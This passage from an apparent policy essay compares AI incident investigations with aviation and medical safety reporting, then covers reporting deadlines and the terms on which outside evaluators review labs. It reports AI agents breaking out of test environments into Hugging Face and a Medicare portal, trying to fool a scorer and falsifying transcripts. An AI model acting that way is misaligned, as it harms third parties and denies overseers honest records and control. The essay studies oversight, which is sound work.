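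The second premise mixes up investigating with writing about the investigation. In *Upjohn*, the government argued that the risk of liability would make companies consult lawyers even without privilege, and the Court answered that their investigations would be shallower and worse. After Capital One made protection less certain, lawyers described companies that still investigated breaches but wrote less down. This partly supports the Court, since an investigation without a report is usually worse. But a breached company has to find the intruder whether or not its investigation is privileged, and a developer has to find out what its agent did. The premise is more convincing for misconduct investigations, because a company that fears the answer can often choose not to investigate whether a manager broke a rule.

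### Two tracks

A developer can try to get the benefits of both approaches by running two inquiries. In this *two-track design*, lawyers lead a privileged inquiry into liability and legal duties, while a separate team works out what happened and how to prevent a repeat, and circulates its findings. In the invented case, the safety team would collect the first accounts, study the transcripts and report on why the agent went through the firewall. The lawyers would consider whether the developer owes the other company compensation and whether it must notify the state.

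Target, a US retailer, used this structure after a breach in 2013. Its contracts required an independent investigation whose results went to the payment card industry, and it accepted that opponents in litigation could obtain them. A court protected most of a second inquiry, conducted for Target's lawyers, from disclosure. None of Schwarcz and colleagues' interviewees recommended the design as a way to protect confidentiality, and the lawyers considered it too expensive. Their judgment matters less to a developer whose main aim is to circulate safety findings, but the developer would still bear the expense. The same three witnesses would also have to give two sets of interviews in six weeks, and the first interview may influence what they remember in the second.

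The open inquiry's report can also contain very little. Capital One's security team wrote an internal report, which the bank cited to show that Mandiant's was different. The judge called the internal report relatively short and somewhat conclusory. A company that sends its best investigators and hardest questions to the lawyers can still truthfully say that it has circulated its safety findings. In the invented case, the general counsel could have the manager's ignored alert investigated only on the privileged track, and the safety report would then list the firewall as the cause.

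Because opponents can obtain the safety report, lawyers will want to edit it, and may remove the same recommendations as before. A developer can let them correct errors and mark trade secrets, but give the head of safety control of the final text and keep a record of every deletion. It also has to use separate teams for the two reports. If the same researcher writes both, a court may conclude that the privileged one would have been written even without the prospect of litigation, as in Capital One. An outside body required Target's open inquiry and received the results, so Target's lawyers could not simply cancel it, but a voluntary inquiry lacks that protection.

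Schwarcz and colleagues propose instead to change the law by creating a privilege that begins when the incident occurs, rather than when the company hires a lawyer. It would cover discussions among the company's own technical staff, and the company would not lose it by sharing a report with regulators, insurers or business partners. In exchange, companies would have to disclose standardised facts about each breach, which plaintiffs and regulators could use. A similar law for AI incidents would remove most of developers' reason for not putting recommendations in writing. It would also deny injured people the developer's frankest account of what went wrong, so they would depend on the standardised facts. If these included the firewall setting but not the ignored alert, the owner of the damaged server would be worse off than under current law.

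## Keeping safety investigations apart from discipline

Legal privilege can keep a witness's account from courts and opponents, but it does not help a manager who fears his own employer. Aviation has dealt with that fear for decades by having safety investigators work to prevent further accidents without assigning blame. They keep witnesses' accounts from the people who do assign blame so that witnesses will speak candidly. A pilot who thinks he could lose his licence for an honest answer will give a guarded one, and the investigators may then fix the wrong thing.

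### Annex 13

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international standards for accident investigations in Annex 13. The annex makes prevention the "sole objective" of an investigation and expressly excludes apportioning blame or liability, according to SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations*, a page in an online aviation safety library. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) adds that identifying a cause does not imply that anyone was at fault. In the invented case, investigators following these rules could write that the test continued after an alert and that this contributed to the intrusion, without finding that the manager had done wrong.

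Annex 13 protects certain investigation records, including witness statements and cockpit voice recordings. An older note to the annex, which SKYbrary reproduces, explains that people may stop volunteering information to investigators if it turns up in disciplinary or criminal proceedings. Workshop slides from ICAO state that protection of cockpit recordings begins when the accident occurs and continues after the final report. These recordings capture people talking at work, so their closest equivalent at an AI developer is the chat in which on-call staff discuss an alert. An agent's transcript is more like flight data, because a machine doesn't need a promise of protection to produce a candid record.

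The protection has limits. If someone wants a protected record for a purpose other than safety, a government body designated by the state applies a *balancing test* to decide which of the competing public interests should prevail. Suppose a prosecutor wants the manager's statement to prove that he knew the agent had left its test environment. The government body would weigh the value of the prosecution against the risk that managers in later investigations will say less. If the alert system's log already shows what he read and when, the prosecutor has less need of the statement. The government body, not the airline, decides each case, and secrecy is the default.

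Air accident investigators must publish their findings. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a chart from the airlines' trade association IATA, shows that a preliminary report with factual information is due within 30 days and a public final report within 12 months. If the final report is late, investigators publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. On that timetable, the engineer's developer would have a factual report about twelve days before the planned release.

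States have to write these protections into their own law, and many haven't. Slides hosted by SKYbrary (2020) report worldwide implementation of about 49% for one audit question, on whether a country's primary legislation keeps cockpit recordings from the public and from uses other than investigation.

### A third party that removes the names

Most safety problems never cause an accident, so no accident investigator asks about them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wants people to report them, but it can also fine pilots and suspend their licences. In 1975 it therefore arranged for the space agency NASA, which has no such powers, to receive the reports. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System works.

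Anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can send NASA a report with a strip that identifies them. NASA first checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident, and if it does, passes it to the authorities with the names still attached. For all other reports, NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. It then stamps the strip with the time and returns it without keeping a copy. It deletes anything that could identify the reporter or other people in the report, and shares the findings with the FAA, the industry and the public.

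The returned strip is also a receipt. The FAA may learn about the same violation from another source, and it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found him in violation during the previous five years;
- he can prove that he sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he should have noticed it.

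The pilot gets two protections that an AI developer could offer separately. NASA hides who wrote the report, and the waiver limits the penalty if the FAA finds out anyway. The waiver covers only FAA penalties, so it doesn't by itself stop an airline from dismissing the pilot.

These terms are of limited use to the manager in the invented case. If the agent committed a crime by reading another company's files, his report would lose both protections. The system works best for near misses. OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 was a near miss for eleven days. Under this kind of scheme, someone on duty could have anonymously reported doubts during that time about letting the run continue.

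### What an airline may say during an investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigates US air accidents. It admits the airline and the manufacturer to the investigation as "parties" because it needs their knowledge of the aircraft. Under the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the parties must promptly give the NTSB what they obtain and may not release it before the NTSB does, with some exceptions. An airline may tell its own staff what they need to know to fix a safety problem. Other releases need approval from the NTSB's investigator-in-charge, and FindLaw's *Provision and dissemination of investigative information* lists updates to employees or customers among them.

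The parties cannot send lawyers to take part in the investigation. On the NTSB form, their representatives certify that they hold no legal position and are taking part to help the safety investigation, not to prepare for litigation. They also promise not to claim privilege in later lawsuits for information they received through the investigation. The facts can still be used in court at the appropriate time.

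This rule requires companies to stay silent, partly because each party would like the public to hear its own version first. An AI developer that investigates itself faces no such restriction. It can publicly blame a firewall on the second day while telling an engineer who disagrees to keep quiet.

### Reports of medical errors

US health care has had a similar system since the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals and doctors can voluntarily send reports and analyses of errors to specialised patient safety organisations. The law calls this material *patient safety work product*, and *Understanding Confidentiality of Patient Safety Work Product*, from the US health department (HHS), explains that it is generally privileged and confidential. The U.S. Code (2010) allows voluntary disclosure of material that doesn't identify anyone. Material that a hospital shares under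 one of the law's exceptions generally stays protected, so a hospital has less reason than Capital One did to worry that a useful report will reach too many people.

The law does not protect the underlying records. *Understanding Patient Safety Organizations*, a guide by the law firm Mitchell Williams, explains that a patient's medical record is never work product. Information that state law requires the hospital to report is generally not work product either, even if the hospital also sends it to a patient safety organisation. In a criminal case, a judge can also release work product after reviewing it privately, if it contains material evidence of a crime and that evidence is unavailable elsewhere. If Congress copied this law for AI, the incident reports that SB 53 requires would probably fall outside the protection.

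### What the four systems have in common

| System | Kept confidential | Published or shared | Main limit on secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 13 | Witness statements, cockpit recordings | Final report on causes | Balancing test |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Names of reporters and others involved | Findings without names | Crimes and accidents |
| NTSB party rule | Information from the investigation | The NTSB's own releases | Ends when the NTSB publishes |
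| Patient safety law | Error reports and analyses | Material that identifies nobody | Original records, reports required by state law |

Each system protects a whole class of material, and nobody has to show that a particular pilot would have lied without the protection. The rules mainly bind the people who receive or hold the information, so a pilot who has reported a near miss to NASA can still tell his colleagues about it. Even the NTSB's party rule covers what the parties obtain through the investigation, and it has an end date. A developer can cite these systems in favour of keeping every witness statement within the incident team, but they give it much less reason to forbid every witness to talk.

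### Whether protection brings in more reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System received its millionth report after 36 years, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2012). That is an average of about 28,000 a year, though by then more than 60,000 were arriving annually. NASA (2017) put the total at over 1.3 million. NASA's programme director said in 2012 that the programme had never violated a reporter's confidentiality, and the FAA repeated the claim in 2021. The director also credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary activity during critical phases of flight.

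These figures show that people will use a protected channel for decades, but not how many would have reported without the protection. The growth could have come from more flying, easier online filing or greater trust. Airlines can also forward copies from their internal systems, which increases the count without anyone becoming more candid. Pilots also have a reason to file because the receipt can save their licence, so it is hard to separate the effect of secrecy from that of the waiver. Comparing reporting before and after a change in the immunity would give better evidence. Opponents of such a change told Congress around 1979 that it would damage safety, but this was a prediction, and they wanted to keep the immunity.

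The evidence from health care is no stronger. HHS reasons that confidentiality lets providers report errors without fear of greater liability, and that more reports lead to a better understanding of errors. This is plausible, but it explains the law's purpose rather than measuring its effect.

### Just culture and the ignored alert

A safety system that never punished anyone would protect reckless people as well as those who made honest mistakes. Under the usual compromise, called *just culture*, the organisation does not punish honest mistakes but does punish recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. The FAA's waiver similarly distinguishes inadvertent violations from deliberate ones, though a deliberate violation need not be reckless. For example, a manager might break a rule requiring him to shut down a test because he believes that a shutdown would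 erase evidence.

There are at least three possible explanations for why the manager in the invented case broke company rules by letting the test run past the first alert:

- The monitor had produced forty false alarms that month, and he took this for another. That is an honest error, and the developer should fix the monitor.
- He understood that the agent had reached another company's server, but he wanted results by Monday. That is reckless.
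- Every manager let tests run past the first alert, and their superiors knew. He broke the rule deliberately, but punishing him alone would leave the practice in place.

Logs may show that an employee opened an alert, but not how he interpreted it. Safety investigators therefore most need him to explain his interpretation, which could also get him dismissed. If the personnel department can read his explanation, he has a strong reason to call the alert a false alarm, whether or not it was one.

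Safety investigators do not share an employee's statement with the personnel department, which has to build any disciplinary case from the logs, the chats and its own interview. The facts themselves are not protected. The same rule should stop the security team from reading an engineer's safety interview to find out whom she has been talking to.

Protecting staff statements from use in discipline will let some reckless people escape punishment. As an invented example, suppose that staff mistakes contribute to 20 incidents a year, two of them through recklessness, and that staff give a full account of five incidents without protection and fifteen with it. Protection then lets the developer learn about the causes of ten more incidents, and it gives up at most two statements that it might have wanted for discipline. This is worthwhile if the developer can usually identify recklessness from the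 logs anyway, but not if it can't and a reckless manager goes on to run the next test. Nobody has measured whether protection triples the number of full accounts, as this example assumes.

Someone also has to decide which mistakes were reckless. Managers can call an error reckless because they dislike the employee who made it, or excuse a vice-president's recklessness as an honest mistake. Employees will trust the decision more if they know before the interview who will make it and whether that person reports to anyone involved in the incident.

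### What may not carry over to AI developers

Aviation keeps the operator, the regulator and the investigator separate. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. It endorses an earlier proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to add two aviation principles to the EU AI Act, independent investigators and reporting that is separate from liability. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act currently has providers investigate their own incidents and does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report the result. The Code of Practice requires more structured reporting from developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

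The hardest difference to remove is that an AI developer both investigates its staff and can fire them, whereas in aviation NASA receives a pilot's report and the FAA can punish him. If the developer promises not to use safety interviews for discipline, employees can't see whether it keeps that promise. It could make the promise more credible by having an outside body conduct the interviews, keep the notes, and give the developer only an account without names. It could also put the ban on disciplinary use into employment contracts, so that a dismissed employee could ask a court to enforce it.

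Removing names works less well in a small industry. NASA deletes the names of companies as well as people, and an American pilot is hard to pick out among so many others. But only a few companies train the most capable AI models. A report that an agent escaped through a particular package service would identify the developer to its rivals, and perhaps the engineer to her manager. Published findings can also reveal training methods that a competitor could copy, which is a reason to edit them. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shows that edited findings can still be detailed.

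A further objection is that AI incidents are too few and too different from one another to learn from in this way. They no longer appear to be few. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* relayed an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, though many may be trivial or duplicates. The objection about differences is stronger. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) point out that failures depend closely on the data, the model's components and the setting, and that causes are hard to infer from visible behaviour. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. A developer may also replace its model before the report on it is finished, whereas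 an aircraft type flies for decades, so a lesson from one crash can protect thousands of later flights. Lessons about alerts, test environments and staffing should last longer than lessons about one model's behaviour.

### Proposals for an AI incident investigator

OpenAI's Sam Altman told a conference on 15 September 2026 that some accidents with new technology are unavoidable. *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (The News International, 2026) reports that he named the FAA and the NTSB as models worth copying. Copying them fully would mean accepting an investigator that a developer cannot choose or send away.

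Arnold and Llerena of LawAI proposed such an investigator for the United States the same month. Common Dreams reports their objection that everyone known to have examined the Hugging Face attack did so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, has the staff to examine the systems involved, and can bring in outside experts such as METR. Such a body could have demanded the transcripts at the outset, whereas METR received them only on its third visit. It would also need the power to order evidence preserved on the first day.

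*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" for each frontier system before releasing it to the public. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. If the invented developer had claimed that its agents could not leave the test environment, the engineer's discovery would count without proof of harm. Developers would have to carry out the resulting recommendations, whereas the NTSB can only recommend changes and relies on the FAA and others to adopt them.

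Governments have so far been more interested in regulators than in separate investigators. Australia's government proposed an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent accessed files linked to a Medicare data portal. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties and would enforce duties to disclose rogue behaviour rapidly. Such a regulator would have the same problem the FAA had, because the people who know most about an incident would have to report to the body that can penalise their employer. In the United States, a bill described by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu would require developers to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records. Those records would make a later investigation easier but wouldn't make witnesses less afraid to speak.

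*Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, responded to the proposal by warning that overly broad disclosure duties could burden developers and produce information of little value. His objection applies more strongly to a database than to an investigator that examines only a few serious cases. With tens of thousands of incidents under review, an investigator would have to turn almost all of them down. Arnold and Llerena's plan includes clear triggers for this or a similar reason. The choice of trigger matters because a body that can act only after serious damage will overlook the kinds of ignored alerts and near misses that aviation collects reports of through NASA.

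An investigator with strong legal powers could also make witnesses more guarded, since it can force the manager to answer but not to be forthcoming. Arnold and Llerena propose protecting confidential information, which helps with trade secrets, but getting an honest account from the manager would also require a law that stops his employer from using it against him.

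## When findings must leave the company and who may publish them

Until a government sets up such an investigator, developers mostly decide which of their findings outsiders see. They lose that choice where a law requires them to report by a deadline, and they give up part of it when they sign a contract that lets an outside assessor publish.

Authorities, injured third parties, outside assessors and the public all have some claim on the findings, for different purposes. In the hypothetical case, the company whose server the agent entered needs to know at once which files the agent read and how it got in, but has little use for the agent's reasoning. A state authority needs enough information to judge whether other people are in danger, and can receive it in confidence. An assessor needs the raw records, including the embarrassing ones, and can promise to keep parts of them secret. The public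 needs to know the cause and how often similar incidents happen. It can usually wait until someone has fixed the flaw, but nobody negotiates on its behalf.

A single rule for all four would work badly, because the owner needs details that the public should not have. The developer would end up either withholding stolen passwords from the owner who has to change them or giving the public instructions for an attack.

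### Deadlines for reporting to authorities

Besides protecting some employees who report dangers, SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice report serious incidents to the European AI Office. Kodama and Chen list the time limits:

| Event | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | No separate limit |
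| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | No separate limit | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days if access to a model's weights led to death or injury | 5 days |
| Death | 15 days if it resulted from loss of control, access to weights or a catastrophic risk | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days for injuries with the same causes | 15 days |
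| Model deceives its developer to get around controls | 15 days | No separate limit |

New York's RAISE Act will add a limit of 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027.

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the deadlines. In the invented case, the agent hurt nobody and did not hide what it was doing, so the developer probably has nothing to report in California. In Europe, the developer may have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of the intrusion.

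Even the break-in at Hugging Face may not have been reportable under SB 53. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, as complaining that "reporting these types of incidents is still voluntary". For an attack that injured nobody, that is nearly right. The only category that might apply is deception of the developer, since METR found that agents had tried to fool the scorer and had falsified some transcripts. OpenAI could answer that this did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. If the category did apply, the 15 days would have run from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, to 4 August. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies, and if it decides that one doesn't, the state may never learn that the incident might have qualified.

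The reports also differ in what they must contain. California's form requires only the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain-language description, and whether the event involved the developer's own internal use of the model. The EU code requires a root cause analysis, the chain of events, any patterns the developer has noticed in monitoring its released models, and the corrective measures it has taken or recommends. While an incident is unresolved, the developer must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution, and the developer must keep its documentation for at least five years. The amended RAISE Act follows SB 53 in most respects, so New York's reports will probably look more like California's than the EU's.

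This difference would matter a great deal to the engineer in the invented case. Her employer could fill in the Californian form without mentioning why the agent went through the firewall. In a European root cause analysis, it would have to explain why, and an honest account would include the alert that the manager let pass. But the European timetable doesn't suit her, because if the developer considers the incident resolved after a week, it can file the final report more than three weeks after releasing the model.

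Most of what companies report to officials stays confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised yearly figures combined across companies. Every three months, large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, and these summaries are confidential too. In Europe, the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

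Secrecy makes it easier for a company to be frank with the authority. It also protects early reports, which may describe a flaw that others could still exploit. But the public learns almost nothing from secret reports. If California's first figures show seven incidents, nobody outside government will be able to tell whether one company had all seven or whether the causes were related.

### When an authority asks for more

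An authority dissatisfied with a report can demand records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI, and sued the company on 16 November, alleging public nuisance and unfair business practices. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which relays CyberScoop, the complaint describes OpenAI's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The attorney general's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

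OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), spokesman Drew Pusateri pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports the company had published, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. No court has tested either account.

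Both sides may be describing the same documents. OpenAI published a lot by industry standards, but a company that sends a prosecutor its published report has not given him the internal records he asked for. The usual reasons for redaction are also weaker here. An official can read a trade secret in confidence without destroying its value, which depends on keeping it from competitors. Legal privilege is a stronger reason to withhold documents from the state, but it does not cover the logs.

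### Bills pending in December 2026

As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a general requirement to report AI incidents. The bill closest to creating one is the FRONTIER Act, which its Democratic author, Representative Lori Trahan, has been rewriting. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that her new version would expand safety incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. It would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

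The AI Kill Switch Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. That bill, the FRONTIER Act and Representative Lieu's bill on incident reports will all lapse in early January unless Congress passes them. Democrats won both houses in November, and several have promised to investigate how AI companies disclose incidents. A reporting duty therefore has a better chance in the next Congress than in this one, though the president could still veto it.

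If Congress acts, the provision on state laws could matter as much as the reporting duty. A federal law that overrode stricter state rules might replace New York's 72-hour deadline with a longer one.

### The Medicare portal

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code sets a deadline for telling the owner of the damaged system, who often needs the information most urgently. OpenAI's handling of an intrusion in Australia shows how long this can take. In June 2026, one of its agents accessed files linked to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, notified Australia on 10 September, and admitted in October what had happened.

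Whatever the exact days in June and August, at least 32 days passed before OpenAI discovered the incident, and then between 10 and 40 more before it gave notice. No reporting law could have shortened the first period, because every deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident; only better monitoring could have. OpenAI controlled the length of the second period.

The deadlines for notifying authorities offer a comparison, even if none of them applied. A 72-hour limit would have expired by 3 September, and the EU's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches by 5 September. Under a 15-day limit, OpenAI would have been on time if it made the discovery on or after 26 August. This notice was therefore late by some standards but possibly not by others, and a company could defend it as normal.

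The delay is harder to defend from the owner's side. Notice came at least 72 days after the agent read the files. If, hypothetically, the owner deleted its access logs after 60 days, the records of the intrusion would have been gone before the owner knew to save them. The owner would then have to rely on the agent's developer for an account of what the agent took.

A developer has some reason to wait before giving notice, because it may be unsure whose system its agent entered or whether the agent had permission, and a false alarm wastes the owner's time. But the first notice can be very short: "Our agent may have entered this system in June. Please keep your logs. We will send details within a week." The developer can send this before it finishes investigating, and the notice reveals nothing about the model. In July, OpenAI's responders contacted Hugging Face on the day they made the connection.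 But Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion, so silence would have been difficult, whereas nobody outside OpenAI appears to have been asking about the Medicare case.

According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and other developers often disclosed escapes by their AI agents weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Nolan reports that by early October 2026, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misaligned activity by its agents, which had targeted the Australian government twice.

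On 16 September, six days after the Medicare notice, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". That is a sensible default, since doubt about significance is an easy excuse for waiting. But the owner of the affected data is usually the one to judge how significant an incident is, because OpenAI can't tell from its own logs whether a file its agent opened was a public form or a misplaced patient list.

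### What outside assessors may see and publish

Outside assessors get access by contract, so their rights are whatever the developer agreed to. The terms at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 varied widely, sometimes for the same assessor in the same month.

For the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI first planned to have METR and Redwood on its premises for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. OpenAI set the inquiry's scope and length. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, also pointed to a list of seven agreed questions and to OpenAI's payment for the AI models that read the transcripts, which cost about $400,000 at list prices. METR could mark redactions in its report and state whether they mattered to its conclusions.

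METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms for a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* relays a Reuters account of the arrangement. Each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the building. The assessors delivered a 61-page report to OpenAI but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected future reviews to be more transparent.

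The two engagements overlapped, so OpenAI becoming more open over time can't explain the difference. A public scandal is a more likely explanation. OpenAI needed people to believe the Hugging Face report, while few outsiders knew the pilot existed.

Anthropic announced a third arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that these cover areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. According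 to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may explain what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it considers the removal justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the material itself.

These terms are the most generous of the four, but only METR has them. Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only assessor in the top one. Assessors in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

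The exclusion of privileged material could also cover more than it appears to. If Anthropic's lawyers took over an incident investigation, they could withhold interview notes from METR as privileged, though METR would still have the transcripts and could talk to the staff.

### Apollo's agreement and the others of November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to work covertly against their developer's intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms Apollo has disclosed. Apollo will publish two reports, each describing its limitations and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply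 because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, lists technical infeasibility, security risks and intellectual property as the permitted grounds, again with the condition that OpenAI may not conceal data merely because it is unfavourable. This condition is valuable but hard to enforce, because unfavourable evidence about a model nearly always reveals something about how the developer trained it, so OpenAI will seldom lack a permitted ground for withholding it.

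Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if it can establish the point independently or if OpenAI formally confirms that it is true, which is called an *attestation*. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo may report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose the engineer in the invented case tells an assessor working under these terms that the manager let the test continue after an alert. The assessor can publish this if it finds the alert and the manager's reply in the logs, or if the developer formally confirms it.

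Attestation is reasonable because people misremember, and an offhand remark is poor evidence for a public report. A company that confirms a fact in writing also takes responsibility for it, which makes the fact more useful to readers than an anonymous quotation. But attestation suits technical facts better than judgements. No company will readily attest that its staff were under pressure to ignore alerts, and logs won't show it either.

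Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would make an assessor much less useful to the engineer than a regulator, whom she can contact without her employer knowing.

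METR's new work at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI says METR would set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this last arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and he seems right, although Goodfire will publish some findings.

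| | Hugging Face inquiry | Monitoring pilot | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Three people, six days | Two people, three weeks | Six people, four months | Six people |
| Staff they may talk to | Researchers whom OpenAI made available | Some technical staff | Approved employees | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information |
| Published | Full report with redactions | Broad summary | Two reports with redactions | Its own assessments, with narrow redactions |
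| May disclose redactions | Yes | Not independently | Yes, and their effect | Yes, and may dispute them |

### Whether the developer's control empties the review

Developers mainly fear leaks of model designs and of attack details, such as the working passwords on the agents' message board. Reuters reported in October that AI companies worried about assessors' staff taking proprietary information to rivals, and people with these skills have few places to work next. Attackers also target assessors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

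These fears justify some restrictions better than others. An assessor who works on a company laptop that stays in the building can't easily carry code to a competitor, and this restriction doesn't limit what the public may read. Removing a password or a description of an architecture from a report takes little away from the reader. But forbidding an assessor to mention that something was removed seems unlikely to prevent a leak of model designs.

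Material that a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be evidence about a model's risks. A source told Reuters that this was a key sticking point in the negotiations. In the Hugging Face case, critics and competitors would both want to know exactly how OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate.

Critics say a developer with this much control can decide a review's result by choosing what goes into it. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, argued that assessors need real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Sam Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", which Korbak called an overpromise that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk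 to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

A commenter on LessWrong objected to the word "independent" in the title of the Hugging Face report because OpenAI could redact the report and METR's access to the next incident depended on OpenAI's goodwill. An assessor in that position may soften its wording without being asked. The commenter praised METR's work and did not accuse it of doing this.

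OpenAI responded to the November criticism by saying that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they have learned informally.

Such reviews did produce results in 2026. METR contradicted OpenAI's explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, in a report that OpenAI had the power to redact. OpenAI also provided far more transcripts after METR showed that the first set was incomplete. But both results depended on METR discovering what information it lacked, and restrictions on whom assessors may talk to make that less likely. METR learned of that training from a conversation, not from a document it had known to ask for. A list of approved employees will mostly contain people who know about the questions already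 agreed, and will usually leave out anyone who could raise a new one.

Critics therefore have a better case against control over witnesses than against redaction. Redaction removes evidence that somebody outside the company has seen, but if nobody asks the right employee, no outsider learns that the employee's evidence exists.

### What a notice of withholding can repair

A *notice of withholding* is an assessor's right to say that the developer removed material and to explain how this limits the assessor's conclusions. METR used a simple form of it before 2026. When readers asked about its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He added that none of them affected the conclusions. In its 2025 review of a risk report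 by Anthropic, METR said it had asked for assurances on points it expected to rely on in its assessment, but could not publish the answers.

Suppose assessors complete 100 reviews and find a serious problem in 20. The developers remove the evidence of 15 of these problems, citing confidentiality, and redact harmless secrets from 16 of the other 80 reports. Without notices of these redactions, readers see 5 reports that describe a problem and 95 that don't. Of those 95, 15 (about 16%) omit a serious problem that the assessors found, and readers can't tell which.

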